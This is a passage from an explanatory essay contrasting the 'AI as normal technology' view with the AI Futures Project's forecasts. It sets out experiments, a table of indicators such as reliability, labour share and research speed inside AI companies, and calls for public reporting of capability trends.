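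Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But researchers can repeat the experiment with new papers whenever stronger models appear. Lifland and his colleagues expect an AI that surpasses the best human researchers in 2027. If agents are still failing this badly at the end of that year, that will count heavily against their forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor will lose one of their best reasons to think AI research still needs people if the original researchers start recommending acceptance.

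### Indicators to watch

The table adds broader measures. Labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, including owners of AI.

| What to measure | Normal technology view expects | AI Futures Project expects | Latest reading | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use in high-stakes work | Slow growth wherever mistakes are costly | Early growth where nobody needs permission, then rapid growth after strong AGI | Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 | Success in one job may not carry over, and a human signature can hide heavy reliance on AI |
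| Reliability without supervision | Improvement that lags behind accuracy | Fixes for basic flaws, plausibly by 2030 and probably by 2035 | Narayanan reports a gain of five to ten percentage points over about two years | Tests may penalise harmless variation, while products may hide errors by asking users to confirm |
| Time from model release to changed output | Long delays while organisations adapt | Little delay inside AI companies, gradual change elsewhere before strong AGI | One software company doubled code changes per developer in ten months, with no clear jump after three major model releases | More code need not mean better products |
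| Labour share and economic growth | Gradual change | Ordinary figures at first, then a sharp break | American growth was average in May 2026; a 2025 calculation put labour's share of production costs at 57% | Building data centres raises growth even if the AI inside them proves useless |
| Research speed inside AI companies | Faster work on tasks a computer can check, with limits from outside | Accelerating progress as AI takes over research | METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before | Companies control much of the evidence |
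| Quality of open-ended research | Continued need for human judgement | AI better than the best researchers in 2027 | Kirgis and colleagues reported two rejections in August 2026 | The sample is tiny and the graders were not blind |

The economic measures would give the least warning. Both camps expect a fairly ordinary economy until strong AGI, so even if the AI Futures Project is right, growth and labour share could look normal until shortly before then. The speed of AI research should change earlier, but a large increase would not settle the whole disagreement. Narayanan separates self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence, and argues that none of them guarantees the others. If he is right, AI research could become ten times as fast while hospitals and law firms changed little.

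He told Cotra that the most convincing evidence against his view would be an experiment in which an AI learned, entirely or mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. If an AI could do that, companies would not need years of practice in each profession before their systems became useful there.

The AI Futures Project's view is harder to refute quickly, because its members' forecasts cover a wide range of dates. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave roughly a 20% chance of fully automated coding by the end of 2027 and a 75% chance by the late 2030s, though he has since updated his forecast. One disappointing year would barely change such a forecast. But he also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow greatly in the 2030s, so under his model, AGI could take much longer if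 it has not arrived by then.

The measurements that would give the earliest warning are mostly inside AI companies, and outsiders see only some of them. Narayanan told Cotra that he strongly supported opening up this kind of information, and the joint essay calls for capability trends, safety incidents and evaluation results to reach the public quickly. Both sides would benefit from a rule requiring companies to report every few months how much research their AI leads and how often people have to correct it.
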